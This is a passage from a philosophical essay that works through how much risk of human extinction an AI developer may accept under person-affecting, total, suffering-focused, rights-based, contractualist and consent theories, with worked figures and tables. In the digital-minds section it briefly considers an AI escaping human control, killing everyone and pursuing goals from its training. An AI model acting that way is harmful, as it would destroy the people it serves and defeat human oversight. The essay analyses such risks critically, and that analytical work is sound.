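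A defender of the model can say that such a launch is wrong for reasons unrelated to total welfare. It would sacrifice most people for the benefit of a few, and the survivors would end up vastly better off than the dead. In a shared gamble, by contrast, everyone alive faces the same risk, and either all benefit or none do. It is a separate question whether anyone may impose that gamble on people who have not agreed to it.

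This answers only half of the objection, because survivors of the mass killing could have children and carry on human culture, which extinction would prevent. Growiec and Prettner suggest that people may have evolved to be more averse to shared risks than to individual ones because a population can replace individuals who die, but not if everyone dies together. A strict person-affecting view gives no weight to replacing people. Anyone who thinks that a 10% chance of extinction is much worse than losing a tenth of humanity therefore has a reason to doubt the strict view itself, not just the figures used to apply it.

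### What people want beyond their own lives

Living people also care about things other than how long they live. A grandmother might want to delay a launch that would probably benefit her, because her grandchildren have more to lose. Bostrom replies that young people also love their parents and grandparents, and might want to launch sooner for their sake. He thinks these two concerns may roughly cancel out.

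That seems right for relatives who are alive now, but not for hopes about what happens after one's death. People want their work to last, their language to survive, or their great-grandchildren to have good lives, and extinction would defeat all of these hopes. Bostrom recognises that people may have preferences about future generations, but his models do not include those preferences.

Suppose someone considers the end of humanity as bad as losing another 40 years of their own life. Their limit falls from 33% to 20% if a successful launch would give them 60 years, but only from 97% to 94% if it would give them 1,400. So a preference for humanity's survival matters most when the expected gain in lifespan is modest. Whether it should count at all depends on whether people are better off when the world goes as they want, or only when their own experiences are better. On the second view, extinction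 does not harm them in this further way, because they will never know about it.

### The benefits of a single release

All the high limits assume that an AI which does not kill everyone will bring enormous benefits. Doubt about those benefits lowers the limit less than one might expect. If people who survive the launch have only a 1% chance of 1,400 more years of life, and otherwise get their usual 40, the average is still 53.6 years, which would justify a 25% risk of death. Bostrom's middle value for curvature lowers this to 11%. Most people would surely refuse either gamble, so the high limits depend on letting a very large and improbable benefit dominate the average.

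Developers decide on one model at a time. If the alternative were never to release it, a model that would add a year to everyone's remaining 40 could justify a risk of 2.4%. One that would add a week could justify about 0.05%, and one that would add a day about 0.007%. These figures treat every year of life as equally valuable and ignore improvements in quality of life, which could raise the acceptable risk.

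The limit can be even stricter if the developer has the option to wait. Suppose a new model would save a million lives a year by improving medical care, and the developer could spend six months making it safer before release. During those six months, 500,000 people would die whom the model would have saved. If they would otherwise have lived another 40 years, as the average person would, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk of killing all eight billion people by more than one in 16,000. If most of them are old and would have lived only another ten years, a reduction of one in 64,000 is enough.

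## How much risk theories that count future people and digital minds allow

Bostrom's case for an early launch of superintelligence counts only people alive today. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, finds this out of character because Bostrom's earlier work helped found longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. Bostrom had planned a second analysis that included future generations, but he now says it "might never get done". Theories that count future people can set the limit on acceptable catastrophe risk far below 1% or above 90%. The limit depends mainly on what alternative the developer has and on who or what would exist after humans.

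### Why extinction weighs so heavily

On the total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains more total welfare. A happy life adds the same amount whether someone lives it now or in a million years, and whether or not they would have existed anyway. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the war with survivors. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater", because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years.

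*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) quotes this passage and adds numbers. If a billion people can live on Earth for a billion years, about 10<sup>16</sup> lives of ordinary length are still to come, more than a million for each person alive now. Minds running on computers throughout the reachable universe could bring the total to 10<sup>52</sup>. Even on the lower figure, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving 100 million lives.

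When future lives count, medical benefits justify very little extinction risk. Giving everyone alive 1,400 more years instead of 40 would add about 10<sup>13</sup> years of life, but the lower estimate for the future is about 10<sup>18</sup> years. If that future were otherwise secure, the longer lives would justify a risk of up to about one in 90,000, compared with 97% when only people alive today count.

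Critics deny that there is any moral reason to create happy people. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, quote Jan Narveson's slogan that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people." They reply that a strict version of this view gives no reason to limit climate change for the sake of later generations, a conclusion most people would reject. They think a weaker version, which gives extra weight to people who already exist, may have wider appeal. But the extra weight would have to be enormous to change the answer. Someone who counted each living person's welfare a thousand times as heavily would still accept only about a 1% risk in return for the 1,400 years.

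One can also care about the future without adding up welfare. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who thinks we owe some loyalty to the future of humanity as a vast shared project. Such loyalty is a strong reason to avoid extinction, but it is hard to derive an acceptable percentage of risk from it.

### When the alternative is never to release

AI might also make the future more secure, and the total view gives that benefit the same enormous weight. Let *S*<sub>0</sub> be humanity's chance of a long future if the developer never releases the model, *S*<sub>1</sub> its chance after a release that goes safely, and *V* the value of a long future. Never releasing is worth *S*<sub>0</sub>*V*, a safe release *S*<sub>1</sub>*V* and extinction nothing. By the earlier formula, the total view therefore permits a release with a probability *p* of causing extinction when

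*p* ≤ 1 − *S*<sub>0</sub>/*S*<sub>1</sub>.

*V* no longer appears, so the allowed risk is the same whether the future holds 10<sup>16</sup> lives or 10<sup>52</sup>, as long as the future is worth far more than anything else at stake.

Suppose, for illustration, that a safe release raises the chance of a long future from 90% to 95%. The limit is then 1 − 0.90/0.95, or about 5.3%. The 10% risk assumed without the release is at the low end of the 10–20% that Bostrom called typical of estimates of existential risk this century, but those estimates include the risk from AI itself. If all other dangers came to 1%, the limit could not exceed 1%, because even a release that eliminated them could only raise the chance of a long future from 99% to 100%.

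A five-point gain is also a lot to expect from one model. If a single release raised the chance of a long future from 90% to 90.05%, the limit on its catastrophe risk would be about 0.06%.

The formula treats every future as either fully valuable or worthless. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) reject this assumption in *Beyond Existential Risk*, partly because different groups may divide the future's resources among themselves. They also think values and institutions could become locked in during this century. They argue against Bostrom's "maxipok" rule, which is to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post about their paper, replies that Bostrom offered this only as a rule of thumb.

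That is a fair defence of Bostrom, but a developer still has to consider futures of middling value. Suppose the release in the example would also let one company entrench its power, making the future 6% less valuable on average. The release would then be worth 0.95 × 0.94, or about 0.893, compared with 0.90 for never releasing. The total view would forbid the release even if it had no chance of causing extinction.

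### When the developer can wait

Now suppose the developer can wait ten years, and that other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year. Humanity then has about a 99% chance (0.999<sup>10</sup>) of surviving until the later release. If a safe release would be just as valuable after the wait, waiting is better whenever it cuts the AI risk by more than about one percentage point.

A developer may therefore release a model with a 5% risk if the only alternative is never releasing it, since the limit is then 5.3%. If ten years of safety work would lower the risk to 3%, the developer should wait, because the chance of surviving both the wait and the release is 0.99 × 0.97, or about 0.96, compared with 0.95 for releasing now. Two people may cite the total view, one for accepting a 5% risk and the other against accepting 2%, and disagree only about what waiting would achieve. Waiting adds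 even less risk if the model would only halve the other dangers, because humanity would face half of them in any case, so lowering the model's risk by about half a percentage point is then enough to justify waiting.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, concludes that safety should come before speed, even though he calculates that every second of delay in settling nearby galaxies loses more than ten trillion potential lives. Because galaxies last for billions of years, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years.

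This comparison leaves out the risk of extinction during the delay. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural hazards have less than a one in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any year. At that maximum rate, humanity would have only about a one in 100,000 chance of lasting ten million years, but a ten-year delay would carry only a one in 87,000 chance of extinction. A background risk of 0.1% a year is 870 times higher than that maximum, so nearly all of it must come from human activity, such as war or engineered pandemics. Whether the total view favours haste therefore depends largely on how dangerous one thinks the world would be without the new AI.

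In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom mentions a minimal model by Binder (2021) that makes this trade-off precise. A launch of superintelligence has a one-off risk *p* of causing extinction, and there is a background risk *b* each year until a successful launch ends it. The aim is to maximise humanity's chance of surviving both. If safety work reduces the launch risk at a rate *r*, waiting slightly longer lowers that risk by *rp* a year but loses *b*(1 − *p*) a year to other disasters. The two are equal when

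*p* = *b* / (*b* + *r*),

and humanity should launch once the risk has fallen to this level. Bostrom's rule for living people has the same form, but uses each person's yearly risk of death instead of humanity's yearly risk of extinction. The table treats safety work as continuous, so a fall of 10% a year means that *r* = −ln 0.9, or about 0.105.

| Yearly fall in the launch risk | Limit counting only living people | Limit with 0.1% background risk | Limit with 1% background risk |
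|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 69% | 9.0% | 50% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.94% | 8.7% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 0.14% | 1.4% |
| 90% | 1.0% | 0.04% | 0.43% |

If safety work achieves nothing, these theories favor building AI even with a tiny chance of success, because a constant background risk would eventually destroy humanity anyway. If safety work makes any real progress, the maximum acceptable risk drops quickly.

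The last column might suit a government that fears nuclear war and cares mainly about its own country's survival. When safety work lowers the launch risk by 10% a year, that government would accept a launch risk of up to 8.7%, about nine times the limit for humanity in the previous column. A new safety technique that lowered the risk from 12% to 8% could then backfire, because the government would launch when humanity would do better to wait.

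Trammell and Aschenbrenner doubt that slowing technology down makes humanity safer in the long run. When the danger depends on the current level of technology, faster progress shortens the time people spend at each dangerous level. Richer societies can also afford to give up more consumption for safety. But the argument is about speeding up all technology together, and it is weaker when a new technology brings a fixed one-off risk, because developing it sooner only makes people face that risk earlier. Much of the risk from an AI release is of this kind, and a developer can delay one model without holding up research on vaccines.

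### Longer lives and larger populations

Jones finds another way that caring about the future can raise the limit. He discounts the future less in his model, so distant generations count for much more. The table gives the limits for an AI that makes consumption infinite. As before, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| Effect on deaths | Discounting | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
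| None | Usual | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| None | Reduced | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| Halved | Usual | 30.4% | 26.9% |
| Halved | Reduced | 91.2% | 91.0% |

If AI brings only wealth, later generations would get most of the benefit from ordinary growth anyway. The gain from AI is then temporary, while the loss from extinction is permanent, so the acceptable risk falls to zero as the discount rate on future welfare approaches zero.

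Halving the death rate has the opposite effect because Jones keeps the birth rate constant. The population then grows half a percentage point faster every year for ever, and after 1,000 years it is about 150 times as large as it would otherwise have been. Jones recognises this concern and gives an example without permanent growth. If the same number of people are born each year and life expectancy doubles, the population eventually doubles. A utilitarian who doesn't discount the future would accept a 50% risk of extinction for that.

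The example still requires room for twice as many people. If land or energy caps the population, longer lives mean fewer births, and the total number of years people live stays the same. The total view then gives no weight to longer lives as such, and the limit falls back towards zero. Jones's 91% therefore mostly reflects population growth rather than the value of curing diseases.

Humanity also has a life expectancy. If the risk of extinction stayed at 10% a century forever, humanity would last another ten centuries on average. An AI that permanently halved this risk would double that to twenty centuries, which could justify a 50% risk at launch. Humanity has no chance of an endless future here, with or without the AI, so the formula must use expected lengths instead.

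A *Summary* of Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* argues that if risk stays high, a catastrophe avoided this century may happen in a later one, so avoiding it is worth much less than Bostrom's totals suggest. On this view, preventing extinction has overwhelming value only if humanity is passing through a "time of perils", after which the danger mostly ends. Anyone who stops expecting the danger to subside must also give more weight to the interests of living people.

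### Digital minds and the replacement of humans

Land and food would not limit a population of minds running on computers. *'The AI Dilemma'* (Houlden, 2024), a forum post that extends Jones's model, shows that population growth caused by AI offsets the risk of extinction. If running an AI carries a 1% risk of extinction each year but also adds 1% to the population, running it for another year is always at least as good as stopping. A planner who followed this rule would never stop, although humanity would have less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 years. Many people would take this as an objection to maximising expected welfare, since the planner risks everything for an ever smaller chance of an ever larger population.

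Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could also be "super-beneficiaries", which gain far more from a given amount of resources than humans do. Computers could copy these minds quickly and run them thousands of times faster than a human brain. The minds might not need boredom or hunger to regulate their pleasures. In one hypothetical case, the energy that keeps a person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life.

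*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that the original paper conflates the claim that one digital mind could outweigh a human with the claim that a great many could do so together. The difference matters a good deal to anyone who compares the claims of individuals one at a time, but not on the total view, which only adds up welfare.

If super-beneficiaries already existed, Shulman and Bostrom write, a simple utilitarian would have to give them every resource and "let humanity perish" once humans were no longer useful. The limits so far have assumed that human extinction leaves nothing of value behind. But an AI that killed everyone might go on to build a flourishing civilisation of its own. Let *c* be the expected value of what comes after human extinction, as a share of the value of a good long future. The limit becomes

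(*S*<sub>1</sub> − *S*<sub>0</sub>) / (*S*<sub>1</sub> − *c*).

With the same stipulated chances of 0.90 and 0.95, this gives the following results.

| What follows human extinction | *c* | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Misery as bad as a good future is good | −1 | 2.6% |
| Nothing of value | 0 | 5.3% |
| A civilisation half as good | 0.5 | 11% |
| A civilisation 85% as good | 0.85 | 50% |
| A civilisation at least 90% as good | 0.9 or more | None |

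In the last case, replacing humanity would be no worse than never releasing the AI, so the total view would set no limit on the risk of human extinction. Under Bostrom's definition, replacement might not be an existential catastrophe, because by "humanity" he means all intelligent life that originates on Earth. He also describes how replacement could go wrong. The machines might lack consciousness, leaving a rich and capable civilisation with nobody to enjoy it, or they might be conscious but much less happy than they could have been.

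A developer would need good evidence to rely on a high value of *c*. An AI that escaped human control would pursue whatever goals its training had produced, and we have little reason to expect those goals to include creating happy minds. If there is a 10% chance of an equally good successor, and otherwise nothing of value, the limit rises only from 5.3% to 5.9%.

The total view also offers no good reason to eliminate humans if they and digital minds can share the future. Shulman and Bostrom imagine giving 99.99% of all resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. A total utilitarian would find this about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. Humans might find it more than 90% as good as keeping everything, because the total wealth would be so vast. The conflict is sharpest if humans would otherwise prevent digital minds from ever existing. That would be a catastrophe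 in itself under many versions of the total view, but not under person-affecting views. The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that humans have a reason not to create beings whose claims would override their own.

### Views that give priority to suffering

Digital minds might also be capable of suffering worse than any human has experienced. Many people think there is a strong reason not to create a miserable life but no comparable reason to create a happy one, a view philosophers call the asymmetry. Shulman and Bostrom note that someone who accepts it should be willing to impose large burdens on existing people to avoid creating digital minds with terrible lives. Another version requires only that the future's total welfare not be negative, which could mean creating enough happy minds to offset the miserable ones.

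These views can rank extinction above a long future that the total view would welcome. Suppose that without a release, humanity has an 89% chance of a good long future, a 1% chance of a terrible one and a 10% chance of extinction. After a safe release, the chances are 93%, 2% and 5%. The release raises the chance of a good future by four percentage points and the chance of a terrible one by one point, so anyone who thinks a terrible future is more than four times as bad as a good one is good should refuse it, even if the AI itself has no chance of killing everyone.

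Suppose instead that the release leaves the chance of a terrible future at 1% and raises the chance of a good one to 94%. Someone who counts a terrible future as being as bad as a good one is good would accept an extinction risk of about 5.4%. If they count it as 50 times as bad, the limit rises to about 11%, because extinction would then destroy a future they value less. At a weight of about 94, the expected value of that future reaches zero. Above that weight, extinction would count as an improvement, so a more dangerous AI would look better than a safe one.

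Most people would take that as a reason to reject such an extreme weight. A defender could reply that killing eight billion people wrongs them, whatever the future would have been like. But this reply relies on rights, which a calculation of good and bad futures doesn't include.

Bostrom's 2013 paper suggests a different reply, based on how little we understand about what is valuable. If humanity survives, it may learn more and steer away from a terrible future, but extinction would end that chance. This reply is persuasive as long as people can still change course. It fails if the terrible future comes from an AI or a regime that nobody can remove. A release could cause that kind of future as well as extinction. In *Discussion Thread*, an online debate about such choices, one participant judges the future to be positive in expectation, "but not robustly so". Someone with that view needs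 a second limit, on the chance that a release leads to a long and terrible future, because a limit on extinction risk alone would leave out the outcome they consider worst.

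## How much risk rights, contractualism and consent allow

Killing an innocent person seems wrong even when it would save several others, and theories of rights explain this better than theories that add up welfare. But a developer that releases an AI model creates only a chance of killing someone. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) asked how high the chance of violating someone's rights must be before imposing it is itself a violation, and found no principled answer.

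Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that a right against every risk of death would stop anyone from driving in a town where other people live. A duty that forbids only intentional killing is too permissive. It would not restrict AI releases at all, because developers do not intend a catastrophe.

Nozick considered a cutoff based on expected harm, which would allow a smaller probability when the harm is worse. The natural cutoff is the smallest harm that violates a right when it is certain. In the tradition he discusses, stealing a penny violates a right. If a life is worth $10 million, the figure Jones uses, a one-in-a-billion chance of death has an expected harm of one penny. But stealing something worth less than a penny also violates a right, so even that limit has no firm basis.

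Whether a risk is permissible also depends on the benefits of the activity that creates it. Nozick notes that a railway may be as dangerous to a passer-by as a forced game of Russian roulette with enough empty chambers, yet society allows only the railway, because it is valuable. According to *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, it is likewise implausible to separate permissible from impermissible risks without considering benefits.

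### A threshold for the duty

Many defenders of absolute duties say that a duty applies only when the probability of breaching it is above some threshold, *t*. Below *t*, large enough benefits can justify the risk. Jackson and Smith, in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, test this view with a skier who is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. Shooting him would save them, but he may be endangering them by accident. Jackson and Smith assume that, if he is, the duty not to kill innocent people protects him. A rescuer may therefore shoot him only if the chance that he is innocent is below *t*. If there are two such skiers, each shot may be permitted on its own, but the chance of killing at least one innocent person by shooting both may be above *t*.

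AI releases raise the same problem. Suppose a developer has two models ready, and each has an independent probability of 0.6*t* of killing everyone. Either release is permissible if its benefits are large enough. If the developer releases both, the probability of catastrophe is

1 − (1 − 0.6*t*)<sup>2</sup> = 1.2*t* − 0.36*t*<sup>2</sup>,

which is more than *t* whenever *t* is below about 56%. If *t* is 1%, each release has a risk of 0.6% and the two together have a risk of about 1.2%. The duty then forbids the pair while permitting each release. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, objects that if each of two acts is permissible whether or not one does the other, doing both should be permissible as well.

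A defender can answer that the second release is not permissible after the first. Only about 0.4 percentage points of the 1% limit remain, so the developer must make the second model safer or not release it. Huemer thinks this answer fails for long series of acts. Suppose courts convict people only when the chance that they are innocent is below a thousandth of *t*. Over millions of trials, the courts will still almost certainly punish someone innocent, so the duty would forbid nearly any system of criminal justice.

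This objection is much weaker for extinction. Most people accept that a decent court system will sometimes convict the innocent, but hardly anyone would accept a series of AI releases that was almost certain to kill everyone. There are also only dozens of frontier releases, compared with millions of trials. Treating *t* as a budget for the whole series is therefore reasonable for AI releases, even if it is a poor rule for courts.

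Another possible solution is to apply the threshold to each potential victim, so that no one may face a risk above *t*. Huemer objects with an example in which *t* is 10% and a soldier can end a war in several ways. The rule forbids him to shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. But it lets him have a computer destroy one of ten cities at random, killing a million innocent people, because each inhabitant has only a 10% chance of dying. A per-person limit also wouldn't solve the problem of two AI releases. Both endanger the same eight billion people, so each person's risk rises from 0.6% to 1.2% too.

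None of these replies gives a value for *t*. Hansson argues that any such value must come from outside the theory of rights. He reports that the most common proposals for fatal risks are one in 100,000 and one in a million, and that proposals above one in 10,000 are hard to find. He presents these as levels that people do accept, which does not show that people should accept them.

### Rounding small expectations to zero

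*Absolutist AI* proposes a rule that accounts for both the number of victims and the probability of harm. An option's deontic weight is how far it upholds or breaches the agent's duties, and killing two people counts twice as much against it as killing one. The agent calculates each option's expected deontic weight, rounds it to the nearest multiple of some unit *n*, and picks the option with the best result. Expected value matters only when options tie, which makes the ordering lexicographic. The risk of killing someone by driving to the supermarket is small enough to round to zero, so the benefits of the trip can justify it.

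If killing one person has a weight of 1, an expected number of deaths below *n*/2 rounds to zero. A release that might kill eight billion people is therefore permitted if the probability that it does is below *n*/2 divided by eight billion. The value of *n* depends on context in the paper, but one example assumes that a 1% risk of killing one person is permissible, which requires *n* to be at least 0.02. The limits below are calculated from that value and three larger ones.

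| Rounding unit *n* | Expected deaths that round to zero | Limit on extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Fewer than 0.01 | 1 in 800 billion |
| 1 | Fewer than 0.5 | 1 in 16 billion |
| 16,000 | Fewer than 8,000 | 1 in a million |
| 160 million | Fewer than 80 million | 1% |

A unit suited to everyday risks would thus forbid almost any frontier release. The lives a model would save do not change this, because the duty in the example is only to avoid killing, and saving lives can only break a tie. If the unit were large enough to allow a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, the breach from killing 7,999 people for certain would also round to zero. One could use a large unit for risks and a small one for certain killings, but choosing the unit would then serve the same purpose as choosing *t*.

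To address the problem of two releases, *Absolutist AI* suggests making the unit smaller once an agent has taken some risk, so that nobody can split one killing into many small chances. A developer's second model would then face a stricter test than its first.

### Killing as a grave but finite wrong

Huemer would rather give up absolute duties. If the wrong of killing has a large but finite weight, a probability *p* of killing has *p* times that weight, and large enough benefits can outweigh it. Suppose, for illustration, that killing one person is as bad as failing to save 100, and that a model would save a million people whom nothing else could save. The developer may release it if

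*p* × 8 billion × 100 ≤ 1 million,

or if the risk is at most one in 800,000. If killing were no worse than failing to save, the limit would be one in 8,000. The factor of 100 is invented, and people who believe in rights disagree widely about what it should be. Still, this kind of theory gives a usable limit without treating a trip to the supermarket as a crime.

### Contractualism judged before the event

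Contractualism holds that an act must be justifiable to each person it affects. It has two versions that treat risk differently, as a case from the philosopher Johann Frick illustrates (discussed in Rüger 2018, *On Ex Ante Contractualism*). A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave every child with a paralysed leg. The other has a 99.9% chance of protecting each child completely and a 0.1% chance of doing nothing, in which case the child dies.

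Ex ante contractualists compare each person's prospects before the event. If a healthy life is worth 10 and life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, the risky vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for each child, so it is better for every child and Frick would choose it. Ex post contractualists compare how people end up. About 1,000 children will die from the risky vaccine, and each of them has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg, so ex post contractualists favour the safer vaccine. Scanlon originally held the ex post view but later changed his mind, crediting Frick.

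With an AI release, unlike the vaccine, some people stand to gain much more than others. The figures below are assumed and cover only length of life.

| Person | Years left without the model | Years left if the release goes well | Highest risk at which the person does not lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient with a fatal illness | 2 | 12 | 83% |
| Average person | 40 | 41 | 2.4% |
| Healthy young adult | 60 | 60 and a week | 0.03% |
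| Healthy young adult without access | 60 | 60 | 0% |

If everyone has access and the risk is below 0.03%, everyone gains and Frick's argument supports the release. Above that level somebody loses, and a contractualist has to compare the strongest complaints on each side. If the developer withholds the model, the patient loses 12(1 − *p*) − 2 expected years. If the developer releases it, the young adult without access loses 60*p*. The two complaints are equal when *p* is about 14%.

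That limit would be the same if the model could cure only one patient. Because contractualism does not add complaints together, eight billion smaller complaints cannot outweigh a larger one. At a 13% risk, the theory would accept more than a billion expected deaths to give one person ten more years of life. Refusing to add complaints also makes small risks look trivial. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction means 8,000 expected deaths, but it shortens the average person's expected life by only 21 minutes. *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, a forum post about charitable giving, raises a similar doubt about the strength of any one person's claim to a reduction in existential risk.

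A contractualist could say that people have a stronger complaint against someone who endangers them than against someone who fails to save them. If that makes each lost year count 100 times as much, the limit falls from 14% to about 0.17%. According to *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen, 2019), Frick also suggests that contractualism describes only one kind of reason that makes acts right. Something else would then have to explain why the number of deaths matters.

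Other critics object that the ex ante view makes too much depend on ignorance. Rüger imagines a villain holding 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of which is not bulletproof. Someone must choose between letting him kill the hostage in that box and letting him disfigure the other 25, which would lower the value of each of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see who is in the weak box, contractualists would save that person. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's expected loss is 10/26, or about 0.38, from the killing and about 0.48 from the disfigurement, so the ex ante view favours the killing. Scanlon originally had a similar worry, that a rule choosing a few people at random for painful and dangerous medical experiments might be in everyone's interest beforehand, even though those chosen would take part against their will.

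These objections are stronger against risking a limited disaster than against risking extinction. A pandemic that killed 80 million people would leave survivors who enjoyed the model's benefits while others bore the harm. Extinction would create no such division, at least among people who had access to the model, so the remaining objection is that somebody else chose the gamble.

*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints by the objective risk of harm rather than by the risk given what people know. A finished AI model may already have the flaw that will lead to disaster, in which case the objective risk might be close to 100% even though evaluators put it at 1%. On this view, a developer that cannot tell whether its model has such a flaw could not work out how much risk it may accept.

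### Contractualism judged by outcomes

The ex post version seems much stricter, since each person the AI killed would have lost their whole future. A sick child may also lose nearly a whole life if developers withhold the model, so the complaints on each side can be almost equal. Scanlon argued that when complaints are equal, numbers can break the tie, because otherwise the additional people would make no difference. Eight billion deaths would then outweigh those the model could prevent. If merely possible deaths count in full, developers may accept no risk at all.

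But the vaccine case gives little support for counting these complaints in full. When a million children each face a separate 0.1% risk of death, at least one will almost certainly die, whereas a 1% risk of extinction leaves a 99% chance that nobody will. An ex post contractualist might therefore discount a complaint by the chance that anyone will have it. Because extinction kills everyone together, that chance equals each individual's risk, so the complaint against the release is no stronger than on the ex ante view.

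The complaint against withholding the model may be stronger. Suppose the model is certain to save some unknown five-year-old, who would live another 75 years, unless it causes a catastrophe. That child's complaint against withholding the model is discounted only by the chance of catastrophe, *p*, to 75(1 − *p*). A newborn with 80 years to lose has a complaint of 80*p* against releasing it. The two complaints are equal when *p* is about 48%. So the ex post view can be either the strictest form of contractualism or the most permissive, depending on how it treats a catastrophe that probably won't happen.

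Critics of ex post contractualism, which judges a policy by the harms people actually suffer, find it too strict in ordinary cases. They argue that it would forbid air travel and bridge building, because somebody will die in a crash or during construction, and that person's complaint is stronger than the complaint of anyone who would otherwise have to travel more slowly. Suikkanen proposes a compromise that counts both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live under. This would let people who survive a reckless AI release object to it, but it gives no way to turn their objection into a limit on the probability of catastrophe.

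### Consent

If everyone consented to a gamble, nobody could complain that somebody else chose it for them. But releasing an AI system affects everyone, so requiring consent would give each person a veto. Hansson calls the likely result "a society of stalemates". One person could stop a neighbour from driving through town, and the neighbour could stop that person from heating a house with coal. *Informed Consent Out of Context* (Hansson 2006) argues that medicine's idea of informed consent is unsuited to groups of people when one decision affects them all. Any rule weaker than a veto leaves some of them unable to opt out.

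Philosophers sometimes ask what people would agree to under fair conditions. Hansson replies that people who handle risk differently would agree to different things. A cautious person might reject any chance of extinction, while a gambler might accept a 10% chance. If a theorist assumes that everyone follows the same rule for handling risk, the limit comes from that rule rather than from the agreement.

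Häggström accepts that individual vetoes would halt technological progress, but he still thinks AI companies need democratic consent. He wants it to come through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it, and in August 2025 he saw neither condition being met. He thinks companies need this consent even if their models are safe, because success could transform work and most other parts of society.

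Even such an election would not secure everyone's consent, because voters in one country cannot consent for people elsewhere, children cannot vote, and the losing side has not agreed. The result would count as consent to a particular risk only if voters knew roughly how large the risk was and what would happen without the release. An election could produce a legitimate limit, but voters would still need moral reasons for choosing 0.01% rather than 1%.

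### Compensation and fair shares

Nozick says society can forbid a risky act, allow it if the agent compensates anyone who is actually harmed, or allow it if the agent compensates everyone exposed to the risk. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view cannot explain why the eventual victims of risky but useful practices are owed anything. This dispute hardly matters for extinction, because no one would be left to receive the money and any compensation would have to come beforehand.

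At $10 million a life, compensating people for a one-in-a-million risk of death costs $10 each, or $80 billion for everyone alive. A 1% risk costs $100,000 each, or $800 trillion, which is several times the world's annual output. People would probably demand even more for a risk that large, since the $10 million figure comes from choices about much smaller risks. Using lower values for people in poor countries would reduce the total, but only by treating their lives as cheaper to endanger. No company could pay such sums in cash, so most of the compensation for a sizeable risk would have to come from the benefits of the AI itself.

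Ordinary risks require no compensation if people impose them on one another. Nozick discusses Charles Fried's idea of a risk pool, in which everyone may impose normal risks of death on others and accepts the same from them. Drivers, for example, endanger each other, and all of them get to drive. But an AI company endangers billions of people who have no comparable power to endanger it, so reciprocity cannot justify releasing its system. Nozick observes that even the ordinary pool is unfair to some people, such as a child who dies in it after receiving little in return.

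Hansson's test requires the whole system of risks to benefit each person and give them a fair share of the advantages. He reaches it by revising simpler tests. If total benefits only had to exceed total risks, a factory could poison its neighbours to enrich people elsewhere. If each person had to gain from each risk, strangers could stop each other from driving. Without the fair-share condition, a society could give all its dangerous jobs to one class, as long as members of that class were slightly better off than they would be on their own.

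Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, begins by sorting people into those exposed to a risk, those who benefit from it and those who decide about it. An AI developer's executives and investors may belong to all three groups, while a farmer who never uses AI belongs only to the first. Giving the farmer free medical advice from the developer's model would do more to justify releasing it than a further rise in the developer's profits, even if both added equally to total welfare.

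### How far apart the limits are

The limits below all concern extinction. Where benefits or weights matter, they use the stipulated figures from the examples above.

| View | Limit |
|---|---|
| The duty not to kill forbids any risk | 0 |
| Rounded expectations, with *n* = 0.02 | 1 in 800 billion |
| Killing is 100 times as bad as failing to save | 1 in 800,000 |
| Each person must gain from the release | 0.03%, or 0 if anyone gains nothing |
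| Ex ante contractualism | 14%, or 0.17% if imposed risks count 100 times as much |
| Ex post contractualism | 0 if possible deaths count in full, 48% if discounted |
| Threshold for the duty | No number without a value for *t* |
| Democratic consent | No number until people vote on one |
| Equitable system of risks | No number |

The 14% and 48% figures are the least credible, because they come from ignoring how many people would die. Anyone who finds rights persuasive because they protect people from others' gambles should give more weight to the limits of 0.17% and below. Views that set no numerical limit can still rule out a release that meets one, for example because the company has asked nobody's permission or plans to keep most of the benefits.

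## Whether moral credences should count, and whose

The highest extinction risk a developer may accept ranges from zero to 97%, depending on the moral theory. A developer who is unsure which theory is right might weight each one by their credence in it. Some philosophers think this is a mistake, because what people ought to do depends on which theory is true, regardless of how confident anyone is in it.

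### The case against counting credences

Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, compares two people who each see a 10% chance that they are about to do something terrible. Barbara, a police officer, has promised to practise at a shooting range, but a cleaner may be behind the targets. She obviously should not shoot. Bob has promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he taught her twin brother, but after listening to a speaker he gives 10% credence to the view that teaching women to drive is gravely wrong. If that credence counts the same as Barbara's 10% chance of hitting someone, Bob may have to break his promise. Harman thinks Bob should plainly teach his daughter. Unlike Barbara, who does not know what her bullet will hit, Bob knows all the relevant facts, and none of them makes driving lessons wrong.

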